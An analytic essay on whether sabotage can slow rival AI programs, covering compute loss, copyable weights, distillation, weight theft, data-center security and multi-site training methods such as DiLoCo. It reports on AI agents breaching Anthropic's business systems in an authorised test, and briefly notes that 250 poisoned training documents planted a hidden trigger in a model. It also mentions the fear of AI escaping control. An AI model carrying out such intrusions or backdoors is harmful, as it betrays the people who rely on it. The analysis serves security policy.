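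In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, and respondents might choose differently if they had to lose actual colleagues. But agents run on chips, so the answers suggest that losing compute could hurt a team as much as losing 40 percent of its staff.

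To illustrate the shift, suppose research speed is proportional to L^a × C^(1−a), where L is the number of researchers, C is compute, and a is the weight on researchers, between 0 and 1.

| Weight on people (a) | Slowdown from losing 10% of researchers | Slowdown from losing half the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 43% |

As agents take over more of the work, *a* falls, and the program becomes less sensitive to losing staff and more sensitive to losing chips. The weights are invented, and the formula treats researchers as interchangeable, so it understates the loss of an exceptional one. OpenAI's September report describes the same general trend, saying that compute may become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

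Automation could also create the kind of weakness that MacKenzie and Spinardi described. If junior researchers learn to fix experiments by asking an agent, fewer people will be able to do it unaided, and a developer that lost its compute might be left with staff who lack the skill. By then much of the know-how would be in the models, and anyone who stole the weights could use it.

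## What can sabotage do about model weights that can be copied?

A stock of nuclear material stays vulnerable after a state has made it. An army can seize it, and saboteurs can destroy it, as they did with Germany's heavy water in 1944.

A finished AI model is hard to destroy because its weights are easy to copy. A model with two trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a ten-gigabit connection could copy it in under half an hour. Destroying the data center where the developer trained the model would stop training there and interrupt some inference, but the developer could load another copy onto other chips. Disarmament would also be hard to verify, because a government could delete a model in front of inspectors but couldn't prove that it had kept no copy.

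### Before and after training ends

An attack meant to deny a rival a particular model has to come before training ends. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect states to disable a threatening project "before it nears completion".

Even during a training run, destroying the data center may only delay the developer. If it keeps checkpoints elsewhere, it can resume from the latest one once it finds other chips. If the attacker also destroyed the checkpoints, the developer would lose all the training done so far, so the loss would be greatest near the end of the run. An attacker could also secretly corrupt the model, but this too has to happen before the run ends. After that, the developer can store the finished weights in as many places as it likes. Iran's enriched uranium, by contrast, was still a possible target for bombing and a subject of negotiation long after Iran had made it.

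The end of training is a less definite deadline for sabotage than this suggests, because developers keep training new models, and an attacker that misses one run can disrupt the next. In an intelligence recursion, the finished models would also do the research needed to build their successors, so destroying the chips they run on would still slow the project.

A finished model also has limited effect without enough chips to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a nation's power will depend on both the capability of its AI systems and the number of chips available to run them. A country that lost 90 percent of its chips could run about a tenth as many copies of its best model. That would be a severe loss if it wanted the model to run much of its economy or replace thousands of researchers. It might matter much less if the country wanted to find flaws in an enemy's software or solve one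 weapons problem, because a small fraction of the copies could be enough.

The objection is a good one, but the respite is temporary. In the illustrative model above, such a country would regain its old computing power in 8.3 months if new supply continued, and it would still have the weights. The AI model would be somewhat out of date by then, so in this respect weights are less durable than uranium.

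### Models that anyone can download

Sabotage can do even less about open-weight models. Once a developer has released the weights, it can't recall them, and an attacker would have to find copies on computers all over the world, including in its own country. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, notes that major American companies use Chinese open-weight models because the companies can run them on their own servers. If the United States destroyed the data center where a Chinese company trained such a model, American companies could still use the model.

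The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long they took to match scores that proprietary models had reached earlier. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identifies GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the cyber gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months in its tests from January to September 2025.

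These gaps put a rough limit on what destroying weights could achieve. If an attacker somehow deleted every copy of a leading developer's models, the developer could download the best open-weight model the next day. It would then be roughly three to seven months behind the best released models. Nuclear programs never had a fallback like this, because weapons-grade uranium doesn't become freely available a few months after it is produced.

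The true loss could be larger, because the leading developers have unreleased models. A model's release date also differs from the date a government can put it to use. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* warns against treating the lag between releases as the time a particular user needs to find a substitute, or to deploy an attack or a defense. Still, a few months is far less than the several years by which MAIM's proponents hope to delay a destabilizing project.

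### Learning from a rival's outputs

A developer can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the developer sends the closed model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The new model may be worse than the original on tasks the questions didn't cover, but the developer needs only the access a customer has.

Matching the previous frontier is also much cheaper than working at the current one. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, estimates that a frontier training run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026, while a developer can reach the level of the previous frontier for tens of millions of dollars by starting from an open-weight model and adding distillation and further training. The frontier run costs about 40 times as much now, and the analysis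 projects that the ratio will exceed 1,000 to 1 by 2030. The projection is speculative, but even today's ratio helps explain how Chinese developers stay close with far fewer chips.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of training on their models' outputs, according to Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University. He says it is uncertain whether American law on hacking, copyright or economic espionage forbids this. In April 2026, senators introduced a bill to make the practice more clearly illegal, but Lohn doubted it was strong enough.

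The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* describes distillation, theft and sabotage as parts of one campaign backed by the Chinese state, and says this campaign has kept Chinese developers from falling too far behind to catch up. That claim is hard to reconcile with the developers' published work on algorithms, and Lohn calls Chinese systems impressively capable however much they owe to theft. A government that regards distillation as sabotage could also conclude that its rival has already begun attacking its AI projects, when the rival's companies have only been paying for answers and breaking the terms of service.

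Distillation reduces the motive for sabotage because a follower that learns from a leader's models needs those models to stay available. If China wrecked the data centers that serve American models, its own developers would lose a source of training data. But this applies only while the leader sells access to its best models. In an intelligence recursion, the leader might keep them for its own research, and a rival could not distill them.

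### Stealing the weights

A thief who can get past a developer's security can steal the weights of models that haven't been released. Stealing weights also saves more work than nuclear espionage did. After Klaus Fuchs described the bomb to the Soviets, their engineers still had to produce the plutonium and build the weapon. A government that stole weights would have the finished model and would need only the chips and software to run it.

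Hendrycks and colleagues place theft of a rival's model on the covert-sabotage rung of their escalation ladder, alongside hidden attacks on training runs and one rung above ordinary espionage. The victim still has its model after the theft, but classing theft as sabotage makes more sense if a state fears the gap between itself and its rival, because copying the rival's model closes the gap just as destroying it would.

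Wildeford and Delaney use the same fact against MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They argue that MAIM assumes the leader will become so much more powerful than everyone else that its rivals would rather risk war. If China could steal American models and stay competitive, it would have less reason to take that risk. When they wrote, they thought China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to.

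A commenter defending MAIM under their article replied that stealing weights is arguably a kind of maiming attack. That is partly a dispute about words, since a state that can steal a model has less need to bomb anything, whatever we call the theft. The commenter's more important point is that automated research could turn a short lead into a large gap. If research were ten times as fast as today, a copy stolen a month ago would be about as far behind as a ten-month-old model is now. The thief would have to keep stealing, or steal the research methods and have enough chips to use them.

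A state that steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. China has much less compute than the United States, so if both used the same share of their compute to run the same model, China could run only about a seventh as many copies. It would have to destroy about 86 percent of American compute to eliminate that difference. Theft therefore removes the gap in models but not the gap in compute, and a state that cared mainly about the gap in compute would still have a motive for sabotage.

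Theft also does not help if the fear is that the rival will lose control of its AI, the other reason Hendrycks and colleagues give for sabotage. Stealing the model would leave the dangerous project running and start a second one.

China's interest in stealing models has been mixed, according to Lohn. He thinks American companies are trying to build the most capable AI regardless of cost, while China is trying to spread cheap models that are good enough for many uses. Beijing also worries about relying on foreign systems, which could contain hidden triggers. In one experiment, 250 documents in the training data were enough to plant one. An intelligence agency that stole a model would therefore have to wonder whether it could trust it.

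But Lohn thinks the motive for theft is growing, especially in cybersecurity. Anthropic did not make its Mythos model generally available, and he told the commission in April that China would have to steal the model to find out what it could do. He said the companies also hold lists of thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which make them attractive targets even for spies who don't want the weights.

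The United States may also want to steal from China. CNAS advises it to prepare to steal China's AGI technology, advice that complements the think tank's proposed exercise on intervention. Theft can still work after the model exists, when it is too late for destruction. If Chinese developers kept releasing their best models, Washington could download them, but Beijing would probably not allow the release of a system it considered decisive.

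### Can AI companies protect their weights?

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Cathedral was working within Anthropic's program for outside security testers. The agents got in through software from other companies that handles tasks such as sales and personnel. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic said the agents did not reach its weights, its source code or customers' conversations with its models. It also said it had noticed some of the activity and cut off access the same day.

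The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications and did not disclose all its testing. It also says Cathedral spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's draft report for *The Washington Post*, thought the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

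On MAIM's ladder, the intrusion amounts to espionage, since Hendrycks and colleagues put reading developers' workplace messages on the lowest rung. The weights were better protected than the salary data, which is mildly reassuring. But Cathedral was a startup only months old, and an intelligence agency could spend years on the same target, recruit employees and tamper with equipment.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is weaker evidence that no theft has occurred than a similar finding about uranium would be, because inspectors can measure the shortage when uranium is stolen, but copying a file leaves the original in place. The report also found that security varies across the industry and that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

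*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere, who helped identify what the field should do. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important task, and consistently reported that foreign states were already targeting American AI. The paper discloses that some of its contributors work for companies that sell AI security, and RAND put it through independent review for that reason.

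The most demanding defense on offer is still a draft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what it would take to plausibly stop a top-priority operation by one of the world's best intelligence services. The attacker is assumed to have the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The standard is meant to make this protection possible by 2028 or 2029, mainly because a developer close to fully automating AI research would need it. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, that model will exist before this protection is available.

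Developers may also be reluctant to pay for such security unless their rivals do too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework in which one developer recommends security level 4 for models that can automate AI research, one level below what Thiergart and colleagues want. The developer writes that the whole field must adopt this level together, and accepts that doing so may slow innovation considerably.

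The draft standard would keep the weights in isolated enclaves and physically limit how fast data can leave them. At one megabit per second, the two-terabyte file described above would take about six months to transfer. Each enclave would have to be in a single facility, and anything too large for the connection would travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these rules might make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites. A developer that followed them could still carry copies of a finished model to several enclaves, but it might have to train the next one in a single place, where a missile would do the most damage.

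## How does training across many sites work, and how far has it got?

Developers have usually trained each large model in one place because the chips have to keep exchanging results. A training run consists of many steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of data and calculate a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights that would have made the model's answers slightly better. They then apply those changes. Each step builds on the last, so chips can't properly start the next one until they receive the others' results.

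There are several ways to divide this work. In tensor parallelism, several chips share a single calculation. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers of the model and pass intermediate results along. Both normally need traffic many times within each step. Data parallelism usually copes best with long distances, because the groups of chips need to communicate only once per step:

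1. Every group starts with an identical, complete copy of the model.
2. The software divides the batch among the groups, and each group calculates a gradient from its share.
3. The groups exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every group applies the same average to its own copy, so the copies stay identical.

Because this procedure keeps all the chips in lockstep, one chip that runs 10 percent slow can slow the entire run by 10 percent, and one failure among 100,000 chips can force all of them to restart from the last checkpoint, according to *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024). Distance adds little delay, since a signal can cross the United States and return through optical fiber in about 43 milliseconds. The amount of data to be sent is usually a bigger problem.

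### A worked example

Suppose a model has 500 billion parameters (weights) and each takes two bytes. A full set of weights or gradients is then 1 terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits, and a link that carries 100 gigabits per second takes 80 seconds to send it. If each step takes 10 seconds of computing, a site that exchanges a terabyte after every step computes for only 10 seconds out of every 90.

The site would waste less time if it took several steps between exchanges. With H steps of s seconds each and an exchange that takes c seconds, the share of time it spends computing is

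H × s / (H × s + c).

| Steps between exchanges (H) | Computing between exchanges | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 11% |
| 10 | 100 seconds | 56% |
| 50 | 500 seconds | 86% |
| 500 | 5,000 seconds | 98% |

The example counts only one transfer of the model. With eight sites, the standard method of averaging makes each site send about 1.75 times the model's size, so the exchange would take 140 seconds, and the share of time spent computing would fall to 78 percent for 50 steps. Other simplifications make the figures too pessimistic. Compressing each number from 16 bits to 4 would cut the 80 seconds to 20. A site can also keep computing while its data travels, so the exchange could add no time if it overlaps with 500 seconds of computing. And a company that builds its own network can buy links far faster than 100 gigabits per second.

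### Merging the copies less often

Under ordinary data parallelism a site can't just take 50 steps alone, because the copies would drift apart. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a way to let them drift and then merge them. The name is short for Distributed Low-Communication training, and the method works like this:

1. All M sites start from the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps and ends up with different weights, θₘ.
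3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved, and the sites average the results: Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θₘ).
4. A second, "outer" optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. Every site continues from the new θ.

If the outer optimizer only subtracted Δ, the result would be the plain average of the copies. DiLoCo adds momentum, so each update also carries forward part of the earlier ones, and this gives a much better model. With eight sites, Douillard and colleagues matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. A successor, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and merges them one at a time, so the network carries a steady flow of data instead of occasional bursts.

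Merging less often lowers the model's quality, because the sites spend most of their time working from different weights. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses later measurements to estimate that going from one site to eight hurts performance about as much as a 1.5-fold cut in training compute. If the penalty kept growing at the same rate, training on 10,000 machines would take about six times as much compute as training in one place. Eight sites are a thin basis for that extrapolation, but it suggests that a rich developer with a handful of sites could easily make up for the loss, while a network of thousands of small machines would be badly held back by it.

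### A few large linked campuses

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, complain that policy debates often confuse distributed training, which runs on one company's linked sites, with decentralized training, which runs on many owners' machines. The two share some methods, and Epoch AI calls both "decentralized". But companies already train frontier models across several data centers, while models trained over the internet have used about a thousandth as much compute, or less.

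Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra in more than one data center, according to Patel and colleagues. Kryś and colleagues say the same of Google's Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but note that the distances between the sites are not public.

Meta has published more detail than most companies. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) report in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in a single building, and that since Llama 4 it has run training jobs on about 100,000 chips in several buildings. Meta keeps tensor parallelism inside small zones of each building and uses data parallelism between buildings, so only 11.3 percent of the traffic crosses between buildings.

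Meta's buildings are probably close together. Li and colleagues put the 99th-percentile delay between buildings at 85 microseconds, and light in a fiber covers only about 17 kilometers in that time. An attacker would still find all the chips in one district. Meta expects limited power to force it to link regions more than 200 kilometers apart as it moves toward training on millions of chips.

Yet Meta considers only "lossless" methods for these links, meaning methods that don't change the result of training, because other methods would complicate its researchers' tuning and debugging. That rules out DiLoCo, which means Meta would rather pay for bandwidth than merge its copies less often.

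Linked campuses match the frontier in training compute, at least when the buildings are close together. There is less public evidence for long distances. In 2025, Nvidia tested data parallelism with a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, and Microsoft has described plans to connect large AI sites in different regions, including one in Wisconsin, for training. Tests like Nvidia's show that the connection works, but they don't show that anyone has completed a frontier training run over it.

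### A 10-gigawatt run on paper

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works out what a much larger run over long distances would require. Its design uses 10 gigawatts of power, which no American site can readily supply. It divides the chips among 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects them with 4,800 kilometers of fiber.

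The run would train a model with 72 trillion parameters for about 100 days. Its training compute would be 5 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The sites would exchange gradients after every step, which would avoid DiLoCo's loss of quality.

The calculation depends on batch size, because larger batches mean fewer steps and so fewer exchanges between sites. Beyond some size, though, larger batches waste computation. Epoch AI extrapolated from published research and put that limit at about 1.1 billion tokens (pieces of text) per batch. The model would learn from 2,000 trillion tokens, so the run would need about 1.8 million steps, each lasting a little under five seconds. To add no more than 5 percent to the training time, the sites would have to finish each exchange within a quarter of a second.

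Links of 6 petabits per second would do it in about 220 milliseconds. Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, and 60,000 times that of the link in the worked example. It could carry the example's terabyte in just over a millisecond.

Epoch AI estimates that the network would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centers, with $290 million for laying the fiber and $120 million for switches. In the worst case, where no communication overlaps with computing, a 100-day run would take five days longer. The most doubtful assumption is the batch size, which is many times larger than any that developers have publicly described. If the largest useful batch were half that size, the sites would have to exchange gradients twice as often, and the network would need more than twice the bandwidth to keep the delay within 5 percent.

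The reason to spread training across sites is to get enough power. American utilities take more than 55 months to process a request to connect a load of 200 megawatts or more, and many prefer several smaller customers in different regions to one very large customer that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI's study shows that distance would not stop a determined company with plenty of money, but Epoch AI expects companies to choose a single large campus when they can. Linked sites need permits in many places, their connections can fail, and a future training method might require more communication than they can handle.

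### Decoupled DiLoCo

Google DeepMind has worked on the opposite approach, which needs only ordinary links. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo team, April 2026) describes a version of DiLoCo in which the sites no longer wait for one another.

The system divides the chips into groups called learners, and each learner trains its own copy of the model. A central program, the syncer, collects one fragment of the model at a time from whichever learners are ready. If it has time to spare, it waits briefly for slower ones. It then merges the fragments, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data, and sends the result back. A learner that fails briefly rejoins with slightly outdated weights and catches up as new fragments arrive. After a longer failure, it copies its weights from a working learner.

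The savings in bandwidth are very large. The Decoupled DiLoCo team simulated a 5-billion-parameter model, eight data centers and steps of one second, and calculated the bandwidth needed to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time:

| Method | Gigabits per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 198 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 3.3 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit compression | 0.84 |

If the required bandwidth grows in proportion to model size, a 500-billion-parameter model with the same step time would need about 84 gigabits per second. A 100-gigabit link would then be enough, though it is far too slow for ordinary data parallelism in the worked example.

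The team also simulated hardware failures. In the main test, 1.2 million chips each failed about once a year on average, so a chip failed roughly every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88 percent of its potential computing time on useful work. Ordinary data parallelism reached 27 percent, or 58 percent in an "elastic" version that can drop broken chips and continue. The chart in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), a summary for general readers, uses the 27 percent figure. The 58 percent figure is the fairer comparison, because Google already uses elastic training. These figures also describe random failures of individual chips, which have little in common with the sudden loss of several buildings.

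In a real test, the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard reports that it ran more than 20 times as fast as conventional training would have over the same links. The paper gives a range of 10 to 20 times or more and calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", since anyone planning a large conventional run would have set up faster links. The better evidence is that the four-region run was about as fast as a Decoupled DiLoCo run in a single data center.

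Models trained this way seem to be about as good as conventionally trained ones. At 9 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 68.0 percent on text benchmarks, against 67.8 for ordinary data parallelism, and 55.3 against 56.2 on benchmarks that involve images. In a test with a smaller model, it did slightly worse after a short run and slightly better after one 50 times as long, which is encouraging for large developers because they train for a long time. But quality slipped a little with 16 learners. Conventional runs that differed only in their simulated failures also varied by almost a point on the image benchmarks, so a small loss could go unnoticed.

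These tests were also very small. Of the runs whose quality the team measured, the one that used the most compute trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so that run took about 3 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is more than 16,000 times larger. Google may have privately tried the method on something bigger, but the published evidence doesn't show that it works for frontier models.

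### Many small machines

Training over the internet is harder. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, with ordinary data parallelism at that speed would take 5,000 years. Internet projects therefore merge updates from different machines only rarely and compress them heavily, or they split the model itself among machines.

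Covenant-72B is the largest such run, by training compute, with published details. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens with a method derived from DiLoCo. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results. By the formula above, participants were computing 94.5 percent of the time. To shorten the exchange, they sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, at two bits each, and saved the rest for later rounds. A validator on a blockchain tested the submissions and rewarded useful ones, so strangers could join without anyone's approval.

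The table compares Covenant-72B with three other internet-trained models. The compute figures follow from the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (operations) | Times smaller than Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 |
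| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,050 |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 |

Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in frontier training runs grew about fivefold a year. At that rate, today's largest run would use about ten times as much compute as Grok 4 and around 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. This is an extrapolation, since developers rarely disclose the compute behind their newest models.

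The size of a training run is also a poor guide to the quality of the model. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes Consilience as the largest run of its kind at the time, in both parameters and data. But when Lidin and colleagues tested it on MMLU, an exam with four choices per question, it got 24.2 percent, no better than guessing. Covenant-72B got 67.1 percent, slightly more than the 65.6 percent of LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained on nearly twice as many tokens, but Covenant-72B did worse than Meta's model on several other tests. LLaMA-2-70B came out in 2023, so the best internet-trained model in these comparisons roughly matched a company's model from almost three years earlier.

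Most of these projects also look less like a crowd of home computers than their publicity suggests. Covenant-72B had at most 20 participants at a time, about 17 on average, and each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data center chips. Macrocosmos, a rival project, puts the cost at around $50 an hour per participant in its announcement *Orion-100B*, and says almost nobody can afford to join.

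Macrocosmos instead divided its model among the machines, so that no participant had to hold all of it. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that the run used 48 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in five American data centers and reached about 65 percent of the speed of centralized training. Orion-100B has 100 billion parameters, more than Covenant-72B, and TAO Daily calls it the largest decentralized run ever announced. It holds the record for parameters, but almost certainly did not set one for compute, because 48 A100s would need about a year, even at their theoretical maximum speed, to match the computation in Covenant-72B.

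Pluralis-8B comes closest to the popular picture. *Agora* (2026), a paper from the company Pluralis Research, describes a 40-day run in which 330 machines, most with consumer graphics chips, joined and left, each holding only part of the model. The network processed 63 percent as much text per unit of computing power as a conventional cluster would have, which is impressive for such equipment. But the model is small, and training it took only about a twentieth of the compute used for Covenant-72B.

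Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the scores, is easier to spread across sites than the training described so far. Machines can generate attempts separately, using a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date, and send back only the results. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-2 appeared to do worse than the model it started from, though it is unclear whether decentralization was the cause. Frontier developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so they too may find it easier to use distant sites.

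Decentralized training is growing quickly from a small base. Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, and calculated that they would catch up with frontier runs in about five and a half years if both kept growing at their current rates. It doubts that this will happen, because someone would have to provide the chips. In December 2025, the largest active network had about a 300th of the effective computing power of one frontier data center.

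Earlier volunteer projects give some idea of how large these networks could become. At its peak, Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, had enough raw computing power for about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, comparable to the training of GPT-4. A network with as much invested in equipment as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could perform around 3 × 10²⁷ operations. That would have been enough for a frontier training run when Epoch AI published the estimate, but it may no longer be.

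## Does spreading training out defeat a strategy of strikes?

Models trained over the internet are still too small to worry a rival government, so dispersal matters mostly for rich developers that can link a number of large sites. They do this to get enough electricity, but it also means that an attacker would have to find and hit many sites instead of one to cripple a project.

### How many sites would an attacker have to hit?

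Suppose a project has n sites of equal size and an attacker destroys k of them. The project loses a share f = k/n of its compute, and the delay model used earlier converts that share into months. For Epoch AI's 23-site design, with compute that doubles every nine months, the results are:

| Sites destroyed | Share of compute lost | Months to recover, new supply untouched | Months to recover, new supply cut in proportion |
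|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 22% | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 39% | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 61% | 6.2 | 12 |
| 21 | 91% | 8.4 | 32 |

If compute doubled every ten months, losing five sites would delay the project by 2.8 months rather than 2.6. A project that lost its only site would need nine months to recover if new supply continued, about 16 times as long as a project that lost one site of 23. To cause the six-month delay that Delaney counts as effective, the attacker would have to destroy 14 of the 23 sites, or nine if new supply fell too. To cause a 90 percent loss, the attacker would have to destroy 21 sites.

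Real sites differ in size, which helps the attacker. If five sites had 800 megawatts each, the upper limit in Epoch AI's design, they would hold 40 percent of the compute, and losing them would delay the project by 4.4 months.

The attacker also has to succeed many times over. Suppose each strike independently has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. The attacker then has an 80 percent chance of destroying a project on one campus, but if it strikes all 23 sites of a dispersed project, it has only a 13 percent chance of destroying at least 21 of them. It would still destroy about 18 on average, delaying the project by more than seven months. Spreading out therefore defends well against a small attack but poorly against a very large one.

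Spreading training out protects it in large part because a very large attack would be an open war. Bombing 23 sites across the eastern United States, each next to a power plant, would go far beyond the limited strike on the middle rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder.

Dispersal also makes training harder to defend. Commercial data centers lack dedicated air defenses (The Conversation, 2026), and a government could protect one campus much more easily than 23.

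### Does the run stop or carry on?

Under ordinary data parallelism, losing one site stops the whole run until the developer restarts it from a checkpoint on the remaining sites. A method like Decoupled DiLoCo lets the other sites keep training.

After a single strike, a run that can carry on finishes only slightly sooner than one that has to stop and restart. Suppose a 100-day run loses one of its 23 sites on day 50. If it carries on at 22/23 of its old speed, it will finish on about day 102. If it stops and the developer needs three days to restart it, it will finish on about day 105. Both figures assume that the developer has kept checkpoints elsewhere and has prepared to run on fewer sites.

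Frequent small interruptions make a much bigger difference. Suppose each site is unavailable for part of the time, at random, and a run that stops has to wait until every site is back:

| Time each site is unavailable | One campus | 23 sites, run stops | 23 sites, run carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% of time working | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 95% | 31% | 95% |

A training run that needs all its sites is easier to disrupt than a run on one campus, because a failure at any site stops the whole run, and an attacker could pick the site with the weakest protection. In practice, a developer would probably drop a site that kept failing, so the middle column shows a worst case.

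A frontier developer that worries about sabotage therefore has to choose between the familiar training method, which may make each site a point of failure, and a fault-tolerant one that nobody has publicly shown to work at the frontier.

### What dispersed sites have in common

A project with 23 sites averaging more than 400 megawatts each would be visible. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think governments could still track such a project. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a frontier model, even across several locations. Their chip purchases are easy to track, each site is still large, and the fiber between sites requires major construction.

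According to the same article, reinforcement learning could weaken these signs because it needs less communication between sites. Rahman's modeling in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) suggests that facility size alone may not reveal large training efforts. For now, though, dispersal gives a frontier developer redundancy rather than secrecy.

The 13 percent figure above assumed that each site's survival was independent of the others'. But linked sites share fiber routes, and neighboring ones may share a grid. They usually run the same training software, so one serious flaw could affect them all, and they buy chips from the same few suppliers. If a shared weakness gave an attacker a 20 percent chance of disabling every site together, those would be better odds than trying to destroy 21 sites separately. However, disabling a site for a week does far less damage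 than destroying it, and sites that can train alone for a while would cope better with a lost connection.

Some of these shared suppliers are in the rival's country. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, found American AI infrastructure highly exposed to espionage and to attempts to cut off its supplies. It notes that American data centers rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components. Building more sites does not reduce this reliance, and may increase the number of components the developer has to buy.

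The Iranian drone attacks on Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were a small real-world test of dispersal. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, 2026). It advised customers to move their work to other regions, as RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* recounts, but banking and payment services in the Emirates still suffered.

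Ordinary cloud work, such as a bank's software, is easy to move because it can run on many kinds of spare machines. But a large training run needs tens of thousands of linked AI chips, and few companies have that many idle. RUSI also points out that militaries can't reliably tell what a cloud company is running in a given building, so an attacker might have a complete list of a company's sites without knowing which ones were used for the run.

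### Iran's attempt to disperse and dig in

Iran has tried both dispersing and burying its nuclear facilities. It has more than thirty, several of them deep underground, according to CFR. In an October 2009 letter to the IAEA, Iran said that enemies had threatened to attack its main enrichment plant at Natanz, and that it had built Fordow as a "contingency enrichment plant" to keep enrichment going if they did (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). Iran had an obvious interest in giving this explanation, because it had kept Fordow secret until that September, and the IAEA asked for more information about the plant's purpose (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*).

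Fordow was too small to be much of a backup for Natanz or much of a deterrent to attacking it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10*, which argued that Iran's decision to build more plants followed logically from this. The imbalance remained in 2025. Natanz had over 18,400 centrifuges in its underground hall and about 700 above ground, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, while CSIS's *What Operation Midnight Hammer Means for the Future of Iran's Nuclear Ambitions* puts Fordow at about 3,000. Natanz therefore had roughly 86 percent of the machines at the two sites, although many of Fordow's were more advanced. Having two sites protects a program much less than the formula k/n suggests if one site has most of the capacity.

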